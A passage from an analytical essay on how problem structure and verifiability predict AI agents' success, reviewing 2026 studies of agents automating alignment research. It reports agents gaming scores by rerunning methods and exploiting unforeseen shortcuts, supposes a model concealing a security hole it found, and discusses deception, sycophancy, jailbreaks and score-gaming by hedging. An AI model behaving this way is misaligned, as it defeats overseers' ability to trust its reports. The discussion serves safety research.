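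The researcher also claims that in 2023 the task would have looked unsuitable for reinforcement learning, because the attempts were all so far from correct that a check could hardly have distinguished them. This is plausible, since a model needs at least some partial successes to learn from. But anyone who understood the 2018 paper could have written the 14 requirements when it came out, so a check was possible all along. The experiment therefore shows that a check becomes more useful as models improve, not that an uncheckable task becomes checkable.

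The evidence is also limited to one task, three attempts per model and one person's list of requirements. The later models may have seen versions of the experiment in their training data. The task also had a known solution, unlike an open research question. *Into the Unknown* could list faults that a good paper should avoid, but nobody can list the components of an answer before it is found. Better models will not remove that difficulty just by making more complete attempts.

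Still, the argument matters for rating tasks by verifiability. Two raters could disagree because one asks whether any check exists and the other asks whether the check can separate a particular model's good attempts from its bad ones. The answer to the second question changes with each generation of models, so ratings based on it would need regular updates.

### A rival to the older categories or a part of them?

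The older categories already include verifiability. The first requirement on Simon's list is a definite test with a mechanical way to apply it, and Rittel and Webber say that wicked problems have no immediate or ultimate test. Wei requires that everyone agree on what a good solution is, which rules out problems that people judge by conflicting values. He also requires that a solution can be checked within seconds, which rules out problems whose consequences take years to appear. Karpathy requires that the solver can start again, whereas Rittel and Webber claim that every attempt at a wicked problem counts.

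The other half of Greenblatt's description, a low need for new ideas, also roughly matches Simon's fourth requirement, which a prover breaks by borrowing an idea from outside the system. The match isn't exact because a model can know an idea from its training even if the idea comes from outside the formal system.

If verifiability predicts success, Simon's categories will too, at least through their first requirement. His other requirements improve the forecast only if they predict differences in success between tasks that are equally long and equally easy to check.

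MirrorCode provides some evidence that an open design does little harm when there is an exact test. Agents have to invent the structure of a whole program, and they often succeed. Huang and colleagues found a large drop when they removed a task's goal, but this may be mainly because an agent that doesn't know the goal can't check whether it has reached it. If so, the drop is not evidence that structure has a separate effect.

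The need for new ideas is more likely to have a separate effect. Greenblatt's agents made much less progress on the task that required them. In the study of residuals, the only feature with a significant effect was whether known approaches were enough, and that effect was barely significant.

Wickedness is harder to separate from verifiability. A problem stops being wicked if everyone agrees on what a good solution is and can check one in seconds, so no wicked problem is as easy to check as a typical programming task. A comparison would have to use problems that are all hard to check. For example, experts could judge agents' and people's work on two sets of policy questions, one whose formulation the experts agree on and one whose formulation they dispute. If the experts agreed equally about the quality of the work in both sets, but agents did worse relative to people on the disputed set,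 wickedness would help predict success beyond what ease of checking already predicts.

A direct experiment is easier to design for ill-structured problems. Researchers could choose software tasks that take humans equally long, some solvable with known methods and some requiring a new one. They could then run agents on each task with and without visible tests. If success depended only on ease of checking, agents with visible tests would do equally well on both kinds of task. With success rates near 50%, the experiment would need about 85 tasks of each kind to keep differences due to chance below 15 percentage points 95% of the time.

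## What happens to the forecast when a problem is restated?

Writing a test that an agent can use for a vague question usually changes the question, and the new version may belong to a different category. A forecast such as "agents will do badly at alignment research" is incomplete because alignment research includes both vague questions and questions that have tests.

### Structure depends on the solver

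Simon wrote that his requirements for a well-structured problem generally describe a relation between the problem and its solver. For example, he required that the amount of computation be practicable, which depends on the solver's computing power and patience. Knowledge matters too. Designing a house is ill-structured for an architect who wants to create something new, but much less so for one who uses a standard design. Simon suggested that well-structured and ill-structured problems might differ only in the amount of potentially relevant knowledge.

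A problem's structure also changes as the solver breaks it into parts. The architect's choice of a heating system became well structured in this way, although the design of the house as a whole did not. In Simon's largest example, a British battleship, the navy's leaders specified the speed, range, guns and armour in general terms, and specialists in engines, torpedoes, wireless and other fields then designed their own parts. About fourteen departments helped settle the final details, and most had a fairly well-structured task.

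Solvers who divide a problem tend to neglect how the parts affect one another, so a later decision can undo an earlier solution without anyone noticing. For the battleship, the departments discovered late that their requirements overlapped, and had to meet to agree on compromises.

But the solver can't choose just any structure. Dorst, writing about design, quotes a principle from Simon's earlier work with Allen Newell: the structure of the task environment determines which problem spaces are possible. However a researcher restates a question, the restatement can't provide facts that nobody can observe.

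If Simon is right, a category applies to a particular formulation of a problem and not to its topic, so a forecast must specify who formulates the problem. Suppose an agent scores well on 80% of metrics, whether or not they capture the original question. If people choose the metrics and 70% capture the question, the agent will answer the question in 56% of projects. If the agent chooses the metrics and only 30% capture the question, it will answer the question in 24%. In both cases the agent will report a good score in 80% of projects, so no one can detect the difference from the scores.

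### Supervising a stronger model

Two studies from Anthropic show what agents can do in alignment research after people have formulated the problem. One of them, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026), starts from the worry that people may someday have to supervise AI systems smarter than themselves. It turns this worry into an experiment with two small language models. The weaker model, the teacher, labels data, and the stronger model, the student, has to learn from those imperfect labels.

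The score is the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (student's accuracy if trained on correct labels − teacher's accuracy)

If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the student would reach 80% with correct labels, a student that reaches 75% has a PGR of 15/20, or 0.75.

In the main task, the models had to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods, and their best PGR was 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days. Anthropic put the cost at about $18,000, or $22 for each hour an agent worked.

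This comparison favoured the agents. They could invent methods, whereas the people tuned existing ones. The agents also worked for 800 hours in total, while two people working ten hours a day for a week would have worked 140. Finally, the agents could submit answers to the scoring program as often as they liked, so the 0.97 is probably due in part to picking the attempts that scored best on the test data.

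Wen and colleagues also found that nine agents each given a different, deliberately vague research direction improved faster and finished with a higher PGR than nine agents given none. The agents without assigned directions concentrated on a few approaches, such as having the student learn from its own predictions.

More detailed guidance made the agents worse, at least in preliminary runs. They did badly when they had to start from specific ideas that Claude had generated in advance. They also did worse with a fixed workflow, which pushed them into full experiments before they had cheaply tested an idea's assumptions. (AutoTrainess, the post-training system mentioned earlier, benefited from explicit workflows, so the effect may depend on the task or the model.)

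The methods transferred unevenly. The best one also worked on data sets for checking mathematics and computer code, while another worked on mathematics but failed on code. Wen and colleagues tried a third method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, and it improved the result by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. They suspect the signals they got from the larger model were not good enough, but also say the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of particular models and data.

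Before the agents began, people had decided that a small model teaching a larger one was a fair stand-in for humans supervising a smarter AI, and they had chosen the score, the models and the data. They also had to find a task on which agents could not easily score well without the teacher's labels. On mathematics, agents noticed that the most common answer to a problem was often correct, and on code, they ran the programs to see whether they worked. None of the researchers had predicted either shortcut. Being able to run the programs made the coding task a different and much easier problem than the one its designers had in mind.

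Wen and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck in alignment research is moving from having ideas and testing them to designing evaluations.

### Repairing known failures

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) gave agents ten kinds of bad behaviour to reduce, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) had already built an agent that reduced several measured failures of this sort, but the new study also compared agents with human researchers.

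Teams of five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 invented training methods for small open-weight models, and each method had about 30 minutes of training on one GPU. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and a method's score on a benchmark was the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. Chen and colleagues combined these shares with a geometric mean, so a method that improved two benchmarks but left a third unchanged would score zero overall.

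For the human comparison, 28 researchers who had published on at least one of the failures spent up to eight hours each developing ideas. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap, compared with 20% for the human researchers.

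Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, mainly because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a score. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 scored methods, which inflates it. If 150 equally good methods had scores that varied by chance with a standard deviation of 5 points, the highest score would be about 13 points too high on average.

Luck of that size would not explain the 65-point difference on deception. Better ideas may not explain it either, because the best human idea and the agents' best method both centred on training the model to give the same honest answer under pressure as it gives when asked plainly. The agents' advantage probably came mostly from testing and revising. Chen and colleagues propose that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find.

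Agents did about as well in 30 runs that started from a human idea as in 30 runs where they chose their own direction. Giving five agents different human ideas didn't help either, which seems to conflict with the weak-to-strong study, where different directions helped. One possible reason is that every run here began with a literature review, and earlier researchers had already done much of the formulating by publishing standard methods for these failures. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods followed the same published approach.

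These methods transferred better than those in the weak-to-strong study. For all ten failures, the top method also improved results on a benchmark that the agents never saw, and the selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. The trained models behaved better in nearly all the Petri tests, which use another model to generate scenarios meant to provoke bad behaviour. Optimising a single benchmark did not produce improvements that carried over.

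In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on a Petri test of alignment, compared with 72% for the released model.

The repairs had side effects that the score did not include. The small models became worse at following precise instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. These methods still passed the check for lost abilities because it could only detect drops larger than about 11 to 13 points. Chen and colleagues also warn that repairing one failure can worsen another, so they had Sonnet 5 address all ten at once. Simon's architect faces the same difficulty when a good solution for one part of the house spoils another.

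Again, people had made many of the decisions in advance. They had chosen which behaviours counted as failures, read about 25 examples and 25 model responses for each candidate benchmark, and picked models with room to improve. They had also defined cheating, which a monitor caught in 39 of the 1,601 methods, mostly where agents had rerun the same method hoping for a luckier score. The study could include only failures that people knew how to measure.

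### Three versions of a question about honesty

The study's deception benchmark measures a small part of whether a model is honest when people cannot check what it says. For example, a model might review a million lines of code and report that it found no security holes. Nobody has time to repeat the review, so nobody knows whether the model found a hole and did not report it.

This is ill-structured as an open question. A researcher must decide what honesty means for a language model, whether the model has beliefs that its statements can contradict, and what could count as evidence about a claim nobody can check. Alignment researchers study a closely related problem called "eliciting latent knowledge", which means getting a model to report the information it has even when people can't verify the report. An agent could write a long paper about the open question, but there is no agreed way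 to tell whether the paper answers it.

A researcher could narrow the question to which of several honesty tests is best. One option is to compare the model's plain answers with its answers when it has a reason to lie. Another is to ask about facts that the researchers know but a judge does not, then see whether the model leads the judge to the truth. It might also be possible to find a pattern in the model's internal activity that distinguishes statements it treats as true from those it treats as false.

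Agents can do useful work on this version by training models to tell particular lies, running each test on them and counting the lies it catches. But the tests leave out claims that nobody can check. Comparing plain and pressured answers assumes that the plain answers are honest, and the test with a judge only works on questions the researchers can answer. Someone must still decide whether success on these tests is a good reason to trust the model's report on the million lines of code.

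The question becomes well-posed when it is restated as a score on a fixed dataset. MASK, a deception benchmark, records a model's belief in a neutral setting, then puts the model under pressure and counts a contradiction as a lie. For example, a model might say that the capital of Australia is Canberra, but then go along with a document that claims it is Sydney. Chen and colleagues used this benchmark with Gemma-2-2B, a small open-weight model, so the agents could now try one method after another and see the score each time.

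The restated problem leaves out much of the original question. A model that tells the same lie in both settings counts as honest, because its answers agree. A model could also improve its score by no longer committing to any belief. One of the human researchers foresaw this and proposed checking that the trained model did not hedge more than before. People can also easily look up the capital of Australia, so the score is weak evidence of honesty about claims they cannot check. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, raise a related problem. Many safety tests ask a bare language model how it would behave in a hypothetical scenario, and its answers may be a poor guide to how an agent behaves when reviewing code with real tools.

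The forecast changes with each version. The agents' results on deception suggest that they will do well on the dataset. The evidence on choosing a test is mixed, since models can propose sensible experiments but are poor at judging which are best. The open question has no success rate to forecast until someone decides what would count as an answer.

### Sorting research by how people evaluate it

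These versions fall into different categories in Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), which divides alignment research into three kinds by how people evaluate the results. In "number-go-up" research, they check whether a precise metric improved. In "normal science", they interpret experiments, test predictions or check mathematics. In "conceptual research", they can't rely on experiments or formal methods, so they have to judge the work by thinking and arguing about it.

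Carlsmith puts honesty metrics and weak-to-strong training in the first group, and the original work on eliciting latent knowledge in the last. Comparing tests of honesty would probably count as normal science. Research can also move between groups. Ideas about how an AI might deceive its developers began as theory, but researchers can now test some of them on real models. Carlsmith's labels therefore depend on the state of the field as well as the topic, much as Simon's labels depend on the solver.

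But Simon sorted problems by how much the solver has to work out, while Carlsmith sorts them by how well people can judge the result. Einstein's theory of relativity was a conceptual achievement, but Carlsmith does not count it as conceptual research, because physicists could check its mathematics and test its predictions. Likewise, he would class a proof of one of Erdős's open conjectures as normal science, even though agents fail to prove most of them.

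Carlsmith's division is therefore more useful for predicting where people can trust agents' work than where agents will succeed. He worries most about conceptual research, because people have a poor record of reaching agreement in fields such as philosophy and politics. But he doesn't assume that agents will be worse at it. He already found AI models fairly good at philosophy in 2025, and conceptual work doesn't require waiting for slow experiments.

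### Progress or a change of subject?

Researchers disagree about how far agents can advance alignment by improving scores. Wen and colleagues argue that handing well-specified problems to agents gives people more time for vaguer ones. They also think a general solution to weak-to-strong supervision would help agents learn to do work that has no score.

Carlsmith makes a similar case. He expects empirical research to be easier to automate than conceptual research, and thinks agents could then use empirical research to improve how people evaluate conceptual work. In one of his examples, researchers keep recent string theory results out of a model's training data, then test whether physicists from other fields, who could not judge such work unaided, can use the model to reproduce those results. If a method of supervision works in experiments like this, researchers have some reason to trust it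 where nobody knows the answer.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues make the opposing case in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (May 2026), published by the UK AI Security Institute. They point out that nobody can safely put an advanced AI in a position to do serious harm and watch what happens, so researchers have to study substitutes for alignment, such as honesty. On this view, the open question about honesty is already a substitute for the one that matters, which is about alignment.

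Bowkis and colleagues argue that there are no clear criteria for judging such substitutes and that human judgment of them is systematically flawed. Agents could therefore produce a convincing but badly mistaken safety assessment without intending to deceive. Chen and colleagues partly agree. They chose failures with existing benchmarks because they considered measurable problems safer to automate, and they warn that their results may not apply to research that is hard to supervise.

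Researchers can partly test whether a restated problem still matches the original question by checking whether methods that score better on it also do better on measures closer to that question. The repairs to known failures passed such a check, since they still worked in Petri's invented scenarios, but the weak-to-strong method that Anthropic tried on a production model did not. Even Petri relies on a model to recognise bad behaviour, so it can't show whether a model is honest about things that neither people nor other models can check.

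There is little direct evidence from 2026 on agents doing conceptual alignment research. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) combines three benchmarks of the kind of argument that philosophy and forecasts about AI require. The index is for work where experiments offer no practical feedback, but it still gives conceptual reasoning a numerical score. A good score would show that a model can reason well on the chosen tasks, which is only part of carrying out a conceptual project.

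In the comparison of AI safety proposals described earlier, even the best model was worse than human researchers at picking the preferred proposal. No published study seems to have given agents a conceptual alignment question and had specialists grade the answer, as the shadow evaluations did for machine learning.

Such a study could grade criticism separately from new theories. A specialist can usually check whether a specific gap that an agent points out in an argument is there, but has to search the whole argument again if the agent reports that nothing is missing. Agents may therefore become useful critics of conceptual work well before people can rely on their approval.
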